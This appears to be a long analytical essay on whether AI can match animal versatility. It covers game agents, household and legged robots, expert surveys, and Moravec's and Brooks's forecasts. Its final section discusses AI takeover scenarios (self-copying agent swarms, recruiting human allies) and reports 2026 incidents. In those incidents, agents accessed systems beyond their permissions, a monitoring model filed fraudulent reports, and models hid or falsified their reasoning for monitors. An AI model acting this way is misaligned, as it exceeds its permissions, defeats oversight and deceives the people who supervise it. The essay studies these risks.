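Three years earlier, DeepMind had trained an agent to adapt quickly to new games. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) describes the agent, AdA, which moves around a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task has its own rules about what happens when objects touch, and some of these rules are hidden. For example, two objects might vanish and leave a third. AdA gets several attempts at each task. Its weights stay fixed throughout, but it remembers earlier attempts, so it can experiment on the first and use the results on the next.

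AdA learned to adapt to new tasks through reinforcement learning on an enormous number of randomly generated ones, with the training program favoring tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. On new hand-designed tasks, it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players. This was an early demonstration that training can produce the ability to adapt. However, the tasks all took place in the same kind of world, and AdA always had the same body and controls.

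SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is an agent that carries out tasks in commercial video games. It is built around a Gemini model, sees only the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested it in games it hadn't trained on, including the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft, and it completed many more tasks than the first SIMA. It could also follow instructions in worlds that another DeepMind model, Genie 3, had just generated.

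SIMA 2 was untrained in Minecraft only in the sense that it hadn't practiced the game. Gemini's training data presumably included a great deal about it. DeepMind acknowledged that SIMA 2 had a short memory and struggled with long tasks and precise movements. Its memory was short partly because it had to respond quickly, a constraint that doesn't exist in ARC-AGI-3.

Danijar Hafner's team at DeepMind took another approach with Dreamer 4, an agent that learned a world model from recordings of Minecraft and practiced inside that model. Sina (新浪网) reports that Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, even though every new game starts in a randomly generated world. A new Minecraft landscape does test generalization, but its materials and rules stay the same.

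### How a robot turns pictures into movement

Robots have to act in a world that doesn't pause, and most of the recent general-purpose ones use a vision-language-action model. Given camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", it usually works like this:

1. The network cuts each image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints.
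2. A model that has already learned from images and text on the internet combines them. This is how the robot can recognize a kind of cup that appears in none of its own recordings.
3. A further part of the network produces a short burst of movement, often about a second long, as a series of target positions for every joint.
4. The robot carries out some or all of that burst, takes new pictures and starts again.

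Developers train the third step mostly by imitation, using recordings of people operating the robot. A common method, called flow matching, starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a sensible movement. If A is the recorded movement and ε is noise, training mixes them in different proportions:

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network receives the mixture x, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. Suppose the person turned a joint by 10 degrees and the noise is −2. The difference is 12, so ten steps of 1.2 lead from the noise to the recorded movement. In use there is no recording, so the network must predict a fitting movement from the images.

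Flow matching works well when there are several good ways to do a task. A person might pass a bottle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A network that averaged the two paths would knock the bottle over, but flow matching can produce one path or the other. However, this training doesn't teach the robot what to do after a mistake that no operator made, unless it can generalize from similar cases.

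### Cleaning a stranger's kitchen

*π0.5: a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization*, published by the company Physical Intelligence in 2025, reports one of the clearest tests in real homes. The company took two-armed robots on wheeled bases to three homes that were absent from the training data and gave them jobs such as putting dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in a drawer. After receiving an instruction, each robot chose the smaller steps itself and carried them out without a person steering it.

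The robots often finished these jobs, but not always. The scoring gave partial credit for each step completed, so an average score may not show how often a robot finished the whole job. The tests show that the model could work in a kitchen it had never seen, but three homes are too few to show how often it would do so across the range of homes people live in.

The robots learned from about 400 hours of household data recorded in roughly 100 homes, but nearly all the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as other kinds of robots and captioned pictures from the web. The robots performed better in unfamiliar homes when they had trained on data from more homes. With about 100 homes, the model did roughly as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes.

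That last comparison is the best evidence here for generalization, because it shows that having seen these particular kitchens gave the robots little further advantage. It is weaker evidence of versatility, because the robots had already practiced these jobs, while a cat in a new house faces new problems as well as new rooms.

### Walking with a broken leg

An animal's own body can also become unfamiliar. A dog that hurts a paw starts limping on three legs almost at once, without being trained to. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), by Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret, gave a six-legged robot a version of this ability.

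Before anything broke, a computer simulated the intact robot and searched for many different ways of walking. It stored about 13,000 of them, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, along with the speed it expected from each. When the robot was damaged, it didn't try to find out what had broken. It tried the gait with the best prediction, measured its real speed, and used the result to correct the predictions for similar gaits. Then it chose again, favoring gaits with a high value of:

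predicted speed + κ × uncertainty

The constant κ sets how willing the robot is to try something it knows little about. The robot stopped testing gaits once one reached at least 90 percent of the best speed the robot still expected from any gait.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot predicts its best gait will reach 30 centimeters per second, a similar one 29, and a very different one 26. It tries the first and reaches only 8, because that gait relies on the broken leg. It then lowers its prediction for the similar gait to about 10 but hardly changes the third, which now looks best at 25. It tries the third gait and reaches 24. Since 24 is more than 90 percent of 25, it stops searching.

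The real robot usually found a workable gait in under two minutes, even with a leg missing. It could adapt this quickly because of about two weeks of simulation beforehand, much as Zador argues that animals adapt quickly because of evolution. The robot could only choose from the gaits it had stored, so it could not have invented a new one if none of them had suited the damage.

Later systems adjust while they walk. In *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots* (2021), Ashish Kumar, Zipeng Fu, Deepak Pathak and Jitendra Malik trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, on many combinations of terrain, weight and motor strength. One network learned to walk given these conditions as input. A second learned to estimate the conditions from the robot's recent movements and their effects. This let a real robot correct its steps within a fraction of a second when it began to sink or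 slip, without any change to the networks' weights.

Skild AI, a company that Pathak cofounded, extended the idea to new bodies. In 2025 it said it had trained one controller in simulation on 100,000 robot bodies, and it showed the controller coping with disabled legs and jammed wheels. The company's own demonstrations don't show how often the controller fails. If the results hold up, they weaken Sutton's claim that a learner must keep changing its weights, at least for walking. They don't cover household work, where a robot with a damaged hand would have to find another way to grip things.

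### What robots still need people for

In summer 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks set a much harder standard in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He wanted a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He said nobody had demonstrated this, even in a laboratory. He called the homes in videos of humanoid robots "movie sets", with wide walkways and nobody living in them.

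Brooks knows the problem well, since a company he cofounded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He was also grading his own forecasts, which gave him a reason to notice failures. But the Physical Intelligence tests don't contradict him, because although their robots worked in real kitchens and bedrooms, they were on wheels and couldn't climb the steps he describes.

Brooks makes a similar complaint about driverless taxis, which appear to have solved a problem of this kind. He says three groups of people help the cars of Waymo, the largest American service. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, or to give up on a right turn and go left. Gig workers come out to close a door left open. He adds that Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents, and that they caused hours-long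 traffic jams in San Francisco on July 4.

The remote staff matter most for versatility, because they supply judgment in situations nobody prepared the car for. But Brooks doesn't say how often the cars need help, so we can't tell how much they depend on these staff. A car that needs help once in 10,000 miles handles far more surprises on its own than one that needs it every ten. His case is stronger for food delivery robots, since every trip needs one person to load the robot, another to unload it and a remote operator ready to take over.

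People also help each other, and a lost driver may ask for directions. But when no help comes, a cat that meets a closed door tries the window, waits, or goes somewhere else. A driverless taxi may instead stop in the road until someone advises it, which is safe for its passengers but may block the street for everyone else.

Brooks reports even less progress on jobs with more physical contact. He knows of no robot that has been shown to reliably help an elderly person with even one task, such as getting out of bed or washing.

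### The argument for more robot data

People who build robots mostly agree that their robots generalize badly. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that weak generalization is the biggest bottleneck for AI with a body, according to 新浪网. Unitree is best known for its hardware, so Wang has seen what robot bodies can do when the software works, but his company also has an interest in saying that hardware isn't the main problem.

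Hafner is more optimistic. He told the same outlet that the method already exists and that the remaining work, as with language models, is to add data, computing power and scale and get the details right.

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and found that the variety of places and objects affected a robot's success much more than the number of demonstrations in each place. For two tasks, including pouring water, four people gathered enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90 percent of the time in new rooms with new objects.

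The improvement roughly followed a power law, which has this form:

error = c × N^(−b)

N is the number of training environments, c is a constant, and b determines how quickly the error falls as N grows. If b were 0.5 (an invented value), four times as many environments would halve the error, and cutting failures from 20 percent to 1 percent would take 400 times as many. A power law therefore makes low failure rates feasible for developers who can collect data cheaply, but difficult for those who have to visit each home with a robot.

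Companies are trying to collect data on that scale. In November 2025, Generalist AI said that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of recordings of physical work, about 17 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It reported that the model's prediction error on new tasks fell steadily with more data. But lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better behavior. In the tests of small world models, it didn't always lead to more success at planning.

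All of these results support the developers' claim that more data helps, but only for jobs that somebody chose in advance and demonstrated many times. A 90 percent success rate at pouring water in a new room doesn't show whether more data would also lead to a robot that can handle a job nobody demonstrated.

### Intelligence, hardware or data

Results from the games suggest that working out unknown rules and goals is no longer the main obstacle. Leading models can do this within a few dozen actions, provided that they can read the scene, remember what they have tried and take their time. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has none of these advantages. Its cameras may not show what is behind a pan, it can't tell by looking how slippery a plate is, and it has no time to deliberate if the plate starts to slide.

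Researchers could test the hardware by having a skilled person operate the same robot from another room, seeing only what its cameras see. If the operator can clear the table and get past the laundry basket, the robot's body and sensors are good enough for those jobs, and it needs a better controller. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the operator might be struggling with an awkward control system or the lack of touch, and a better controller might still succeed with the same body.

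To find out whether robots fail because of too little data or because of the learning method, developers could train the same network on recordings from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 homes and test each version in homes chosen by someone else. They should publish how often the robot finished the whole job and how often a person had to step in. If failures keep falling as the number of training homes grows, the main problem has been a lack of data. If failures level off while a human operator still succeeds with the same robot, more recordings won't be enough.

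The tests should also include jobs that were missing from the recordings. For example, a robot that had only ever put dishes in sinks might have to free a drawer jammed on a spoon. Developers could let it try for an hour, return the next day with the drawer jammed on something else, and see whether it had learned anything that helped. If robots with far more data get better at familiar chores but no better at the drawer, that would be evidence against the scaling claim. Developers could then give some of the robots a lasting memory, or let their weights change overnight, to see whether an addition to current methods could fix the problem.

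## Surveys of experts and dated forecasts

Several groups have surveyed AI researchers about what they expect, and a few researchers have predicted the year by which AI will match a particular animal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls whether scaling is sufficient "arguably the central disagreement" in the field. It separates the question of whether more computation and data will keep producing better models from whether the resulting abilities will ever amount to general intelligence. A researcher could expect continued improvement and still doubt that it will lead to general intelligence.

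### What researchers thought of scaling in 2025

The best-known survey on this question accompanied a March 2025 report by a panel of 24 researchers, including Rodney Brooks, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, according to AAAI (2025), and about a fifth were students. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), 76 percent said "unlikely" or "very unlikely."

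Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the 76 percent figure to all 475 people, but fewer probably answered that question, because respondents chose which topics to cover. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent, or about 150 people, answered those on embodied AI. Even with only 150 answers, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. A bigger concern is that people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to answer.

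AAAI also left each respondent to decide what "current approaches" meant. In early 2025, one might have pictured larger networks trained on more text, while another might have included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has produced much of the progress since. Live Science narrowed the phrase to large language models. Fortune (2025) kept the original wording but presented the result as backing for LeCun, who had said that scaling up LLMs alone would not lead to human-level AI. But a respondent could doubt that scaling is enough and still disagree with LeCun about what is missing.

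The survey is evidence of what researchers thought about the claim that scaling is enough. It doesn't show how many of the doubters expected additions to current methods to work and how many wanted a different approach.

Another answer helps show how far to trust these opinions. Nearly 62 percent of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic instead of trained networks. Neural networks have since found proofs that eluded mathematicians for a century or more. A symbolic program, Lean, checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so these respondents could say they were partly right. But a neural network found the argument, and few people in early 2025 would have called that half symbolic.

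The questions on embodied AI are more relevant to animal versatility. Three quarters of those who answered agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, although people who chose to answer these questions were likely to think so already. The panel's chapter on the subject argues that a system can't learn how to act by passively reading text or watching video. It also finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that perform as well as humans, and suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks.

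### Newer and older surveys

The most recent large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers when AGI will arrive but not how. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the survey's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. The panelists answered in April and May 2026, before the year's most famous proofs.

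This survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A system could meet that definition without being able to do physical tasks such as opening a door. Neither survey included a question about animals, and doubts about AGI in the AAAI survey aren't necessarily doubts about animal-level versatility, because current methods might match a cat's versatility but still fall short of human-level intelligence.

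Researchers have also been poor at guessing which methods would matter. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (online version 2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. It asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and respondents could pick any number. Only 39.6 percent picked artificial neural networks, which are now the core of every leading system, while 47.9 percent picked cognitive science and 32.5 percent picked methods that were still completely unknown. The AAAI respondents may still be right, but a majority of experts is weak evidence about what a method will never do.

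### Forecasts that name an animal

Hans Moravec made the most detailed forecast of this kind in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999). He expected four generations of general-purpose robots, about ten years apart. The first would have roughly the mind of a lizard and only follow its programs. The second, comparable to a mouse, would learn from reward and punishment. The third, comparable to a monkey, would rehearse actions in a model of the world, and the fourth would reason as people do.

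Brooks published his forecasts on January 1, 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

| Forecaster | What was forecast | When | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Robots at the level of a lizard | About 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec | Robots at the level of a mouse | About 2020 | Missed |
| Moravec | Robots at the level of a monkey | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| Moravec | Robots at the level of a human | About 2040 | Not yet due |
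| Brooks | An AI system "with an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Holding, but open to dispute |
| Brooks | A robot that seems to match a dog in intelligence, attentiveness and faithfulness | No earlier than 2048 | Holding, but open to dispute |

Computers reached the speeds Moravec forecast on time, but robots progressed more slowly than he expected. He thought a mouse-like robot would need about 10¹¹ instructions per second, and by 2020 a $10,000 graphics chip could do about a thousand times as many operations. Either he greatly underestimated how much computation a mouse's brain does, or nobody knew how to use the computing power.

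LeCun often compares AI with animals, but he doesn't seem to have said when a machine will reach the level of a cat or dog. In a July 2026 post, he said that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat. This describes robots at the time and doesn't predict when they will catch up, so it can't be used to compare forecasting track records.

### Scoring "no earlier than"

Moravec's forecasts fail if nothing happens, while Brooks's succeed. The absence of a mouse-like robot in 2020 therefore counted against Moravec. If there is still none by 2030, that will count in favor of Brooks, though less than it may seem.

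Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skeptic gives a 5 percent chance of a mouse-level system before 2030 and an optimist gives 40 percent. If none appears, the skeptic assigned a 95 percent chance to what happened and the optimist 60 percent:

0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6

If an optimist gives a 40 percent chance that such a system will appear by a certain date and a skeptic gives 5 percent, the system's absence on that date favors the skeptic by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. If the system does appear, the evidence favors the optimist by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. If the optimist had given just 10 percent, the system's absence would hardly favor the skeptic. So a long list of correct "no earlier than" forecasts is impressive only if other people seriously expected the events sooner.

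Many of the forecasts Brooks made in 2018 were more cautious than what companies were claiming around that time. He predicted that no robot would be carrying packages from a vehicle to inside the front door before 2028. A year later, a large carmaker and a humanoid robot company released a video of a robot delivering a package to a doorstep. Carmakers and technology companies were also promising driverless cars within a few years. Brooks deserves credit for these forecasts, but nobody can calculate how much because he gave no probabilities.

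Brooks gave no latest date for machines that equal a mouse or a dog, so both forecasts would still be correct if the machines arrived in 2300. A latest date would make the forecasts easier to prove wrong. He did give one for some other events, such as the general availability of dexterous robot hands, which he put between 2030 and 2040.

Brooks seems to treat his dates partly as estimates of when things will happen, not only as lower limits. In summer 2026 he wrote that his dates of 2030 and 2035 for household robots that can get around almost any American home were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one in a laboratory. A lack of progress can't endanger a claim that something will happen no earlier than 2030. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he also judged that his forecasts had held up well but were "a little too optimistic", which makes sense only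 if the dates are partly estimates.

### When the end point is vague

Someone could already argue that the mouse forecast has failed. Brooks used "ongoing existence" to mean that no day repeats another, whereas he thought every day was a repeat for the AI systems of 2018. An agent that keeps notes doesn't start each day from the same point, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than the rodent reference across nine classic rodent experiments converted to text. Brooks could reply that keeping notes isn't the kind of continuous life he had in mind, and that a mouse does much more than solve mazes someone has labeled for it. That would be the better reading of the forecast, but its wording allows either.

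The dog forecast is even harder to judge because the robot only has to *seem* as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, and Brooks didn't say to whom. A lonely owner might be satisfied with a four-legged robot that has a friendly voice. In Michael Hiltzik's *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, a Los Angeles Times column from January 2026, Brooks says that many people think such robots already exist but that "we are not at all there". He is therefore judging his own forecast. He could have avoided this by naming a test, such as whether most dog owners who had lived with the robot for a month would rate it at least as highly as their dogs on all three qualities.

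Brooks acknowledges this difficulty and calls his way of handling it "hemming and hawing". He uses it when a company appears to have delivered something early but hasn't delivered what people originally meant. His main example is Waymo, whose cars call on remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its taxis sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo told Hiltzik that the car is always in control and that staff only choose among paths it might take. Brooks's and Waymo's descriptions could both be accurate, but they support different answers to whether the taxis are driverless.

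Brooks's score depends partly on how he defines a driverless taxi. He predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 large American cities before 2028, and for that forecast he relaxed his definition to include services like Waymo's. This made the forecast easier to prove wrong, though he still expects it to hold. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would let riders freely choose pickup and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032. Waymo has arguably already proved that forecast wrong under the relaxed definition, but Brooks still lists it as open.

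He also grades himself generously on his 2018 prediction that a new "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He now counts LLMs as that thing, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. LLMs are deep neural networks, so a strict judge could say that nothing beyond deep learning has emerged.

### Who has the better record

Unlike Moravec, who overestimated AI progress, most recent forecasters have underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but even he predicted that AI would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard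 mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September.

The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November.

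Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were also fairly close on simple computer tasks but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd blames the slowness of the longer forecasts partly on doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

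Todd and Brooks can both be right because they were mostly judging different things. Todd's evidence comes from mathematics, programming and company revenue, while Brooks's robotics forecasts depend on machines coping with stairs, clutter and people. In 2018, Brooks expected language to come first. He thought a conversational agent with long-term context could be in use by 2025, and a robot dog 23 years later.

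The forecasters were also judging different stages, since a benchmark score measures what a model can do in a test, whereas many of the robotics forecasts concern products that people can buy and use. Brooks argues that research, hype and deployment move at very different speeds. Todd's review partly supports this, since most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But products don't always lag, as revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected.

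This explanation accounts for the past, but the remaining robotics forecasts could still be wrong. Brooks declared two of his 2028 forecasts correct about 18 months early, partly because at least eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. The same reasoning would have seemed sound for famous mathematics problems in December 2024. Todd points out that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. A robot whose success rate at some chore rose from 0.1 to 0.8 percent would have doubled it three times, but would still appear unable to do the chore.

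The best reason to expect progress in robotics to remain slower is still that robots can't easily get practice and feedback. If simulation or much larger collections of robot data make up for this shortage, forecasters who rely on the slow progress since 2018 could repeat the mistake that others made about mathematics. The earliest of the remaining dates is 2030, which Brooks gave both for the mouse and for an expensive robot that can get around almost any American home. The home robot forecast would be much easier to judge, because somebody could observe the robot in a house.

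## What the answer implies for superintelligence and loss of control

Yann LeCun compares AI with a house cat partly to make a point about danger. If engineers can't build anything as capable as a cat, he reasons, they are nowhere near building something that people couldn't control. His inference runs like this:

1. AI could escape human control only if it had at least an animal's versatility.
2. Current methods can't produce that much versatility.
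3. So the fear of losing control of AI is premature.

Loss of control here means that AI systems act outside human control and people can't readily regain it. A superintelligence, which would far exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest, could cause this, but a weaker system might too. Even if current methods can't match a cat, the fear is premature only if that limit will last for years, or if people would have plenty of time to react once it was overcome.

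### LeCun's reasons for calm

In February 2024, when he was still at Meta, LeCun argued that the widespread fear of powerful AI is largely imaginary because the technology hasn't reached even the level of a cat, according to the Observer article *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024). He was certain that AI would eventually reach human level, but thought it might take a lot longer than most researchers expect.

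That May, a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that people needed to learn how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that this could wait until somebody had at least "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* takes the reply from the Wall Street Journal. LeCun had told the newspaper that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S."

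LeCun's reply is about designs as well as machines. *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* quotes his longer explanation, in which he compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. Nobody had built a turbojet then, so safety engineers had nothing to work on. Once jets existed, engineers made them reliable through many rounds of improvement. LeCun expects the same of AI. He thinks mistakes may hurt some people, as they did with cars and airplanes, but won't wipe out humanity.

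In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear. He also said that current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is a problem for his argument, because software is a field where a system without a body could do serious harm.

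LeCun has two other reasons for calm, and either could be right even if the argument from versatility fails. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he holds that intelligence doesn't necessarily lead to dominance, so AI could become smarter than people and still take its goals from them. He also thinks that good engineering can prevent the kind of accidents that have happened so far.

### Dangerous skills without a cat's versatility

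How dangerous a system is depends more on which abilities it has than on how many kinds of situation it can handle. A computer virus can spread faster than people remove it, despite having no versatility. Cats are versatile but don't threaten human control.

A computer virus is usually stopped eventually because it can't change its approach when people block it. A system that stayed out of control for long would need to adapt, but perhaps only in the settings where it operated. For a program on a network, those settings are other computers and conversations with people. Leading models can already work out the rules of unfamiliar video games, so they seem to have some of the adaptability this would require, even though they would fail at ordinary physical tasks in a kitchen.

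If such a system were skilled with software, it could break into other computers and run copies of itself there. If it were persuasive, it could get people to do what it couldn't do itself, and if it were good at AI research, it could build more capable successors. These abilities rest mainly on text and code, which current models handle best.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said that an AI system working against a company or a government could recruit human allies, or play people with conflicting goals off against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If the government then tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether AI had caused the trouble or whether the government or a technology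 company was abusing AI. That would make control harder to regain, because people would first have to agree on who was responsible.

Christiano also describes a takeover carried out through computers. In the summary by Häggström (2026), *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that made it, copies itself elsewhere and takes over infrastructure that depends on the internet. The copies, by then in the billions, overthrow the government. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes him as warning of a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can.

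These figures are judgments, with no calculation for others to check. The scenario also involves AI that is much better than humans at almost everything, so it can't show that a system with narrower skills would be enough. Christiano gives such AI a one-in-three chance within a year if nobody slows down. But he rejects the idea that such a system must first live in the physical world. Patel reports his view that people could have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data center.

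### The incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 are better evidence than scenarios, because they involve models that lack a cat's versatility. OpenAI publishes reports of cases in which its AI agents took actions that nobody had authorized and their developers wouldn't have wanted. It had disclosed 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In the four newest, agents trying to finish a task typically accessed data or systems they had no permission to use. Two of the agents first questioned in their written reasoning whether they were allowed to, then went ahead.

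Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has suggested how training could produce such behavior. If an agent cheats during reinforcement learning and the scoring program doesn't detect it, the agent still receives the reward, and training makes it more likely to cheat that way again. A model can learn this without any understanding of the physical world. More capable models may learn it more readily, since they are more likely to find a way to cheat that works.

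LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. OpenAI's response partly fits his diagnosis. The company has strengthened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring.

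But OpenAI took months to discover many of the incidents, including three of the four it disclosed in October, so it couldn't respond to them promptly. In the most recent case, from October 6, a monitoring model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. By blaming leaky sandboxes, LeCun accepts that AI less versatile than a cat can escape a badly built one. The incidents may have been preventable, as he says, but that doesn't support the premise that only a versatile system could escape control.

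In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills (2026) that rapid advances in science, cybersecurity and AI research had made some unreleased models difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

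Mills also reports that these models don't yet far surpass people in virtually every field, so problems with control began before superintelligence. Mills's evidence is weaker than OpenAI's published cases because the sources are unnamed and outsiders can't examine the tests. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make the model safe.

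None of these incidents was a lasting loss of control. OpenAI's agents acted outside human control for a time, but the company could still investigate them and restrict what later models could reach. A model that can't be contained in a test has defeated that test's safeguards, which is different from staying free while people try to stop it. The incidents show that a system can begin to escape control without a cat's versatility, but they don't show whether such a system could stay out of control.

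### Power, factories and repairs

A system that spread through the world's computers would still depend on people to keep those computers running. People would have to replace failed pumps in data center cooling systems and clear fallen trees from power lines. They would also have to run the factories that make new chips, and the mines and chemical plants that supply those factories.

Suppose, with an invented figure, that a tenth of an AI system's remaining computers fail every year and it can't repair or replace any. The share still working after t years is:

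share = 0.9^t

This is about 59 percent after five years and below half after seven. The power supply would probably fail much sooner. An AI that got rid of people, or lost their cooperation, would in effect shut itself down.

Robots could take over some of this work without being versatile, because much factory work consists of the same movements in the same place. Repairs are harder to automate because a technician may find a rusted bolt, a missing part or a wasp's nest, and has to deal with it on the spot. Nobody has shown a robot that could look after a power station. The best general-purpose robots can put dishes in the sink of an unfamiliar home, but they were trained on that task and sometimes fail.

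An AI that had to survive without people would need to look after power stations, which takes a technician's hands and knowledge as well as a cat's ability to cope with strange places. Meeting LeCun's standard of cat-level ability would therefore not be enough for an AI to do without people, though an AI could do harm through computers without meeting it.

However, an AI could depend on people without being under their control, just as a dictator depends on farmers and electricians who have no control over him. An AI with money could hire people over the internet, and they might never learn who was paying them. It could also threaten people, or persuade them that it was on their side, as Christiano fears. On the definition used here, people would have lost control if they couldn't readily get it back, even if they still staffed every power station.

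The crews could still switch off the electricity or refuse to work, as long as they knew what was happening and enough of them acted together. How much protection this offers depends on how good the AI is at deceiving and dividing people, which has little to do with physical versatility. So AI plausibly needs an animal's versatility for a takeover that no longer relies on human labor, but it is doubtful that other ways of losing control require it.

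### Whether a limit on current methods would last

LeCun doesn't think the limit is permanent. He said in Seoul that future robots will need an entirely new kind of AI system that predicts what comes next as people do, so that the robots can do things nobody trained them to do. His company, AMI Labs, aims to build such systems. If it succeeds, the limit he relies on for reassurance will no longer exist.

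Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are among the people most worried about superintelligence, yet they accept that current methods may fall short. "Maybe more architectural insights are needed", they write in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, referring to the basic design of neural networks. They give three examples of insights that removed earlier obstacles: the network that made computers good at recognizing pictures in 2012, the combination of networks and search that mastered several board games, and the design behind ChatGPT. They expect researchers to get past the remaining obstacles too, since far more people are now working on them.

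Their history is selective because it lists only obstacles that researchers have overcome. One could write an equally accurate list of problems that have lasted for decades, such as building a household robot. But later progress on one weakness they cited supports their case. In July 2025, they noted that AI still struggled with video games that require long-term memory and consistent planning. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was using about half as many actions as people in games it had never seen, provided that its software preserved its reasoning between moves.

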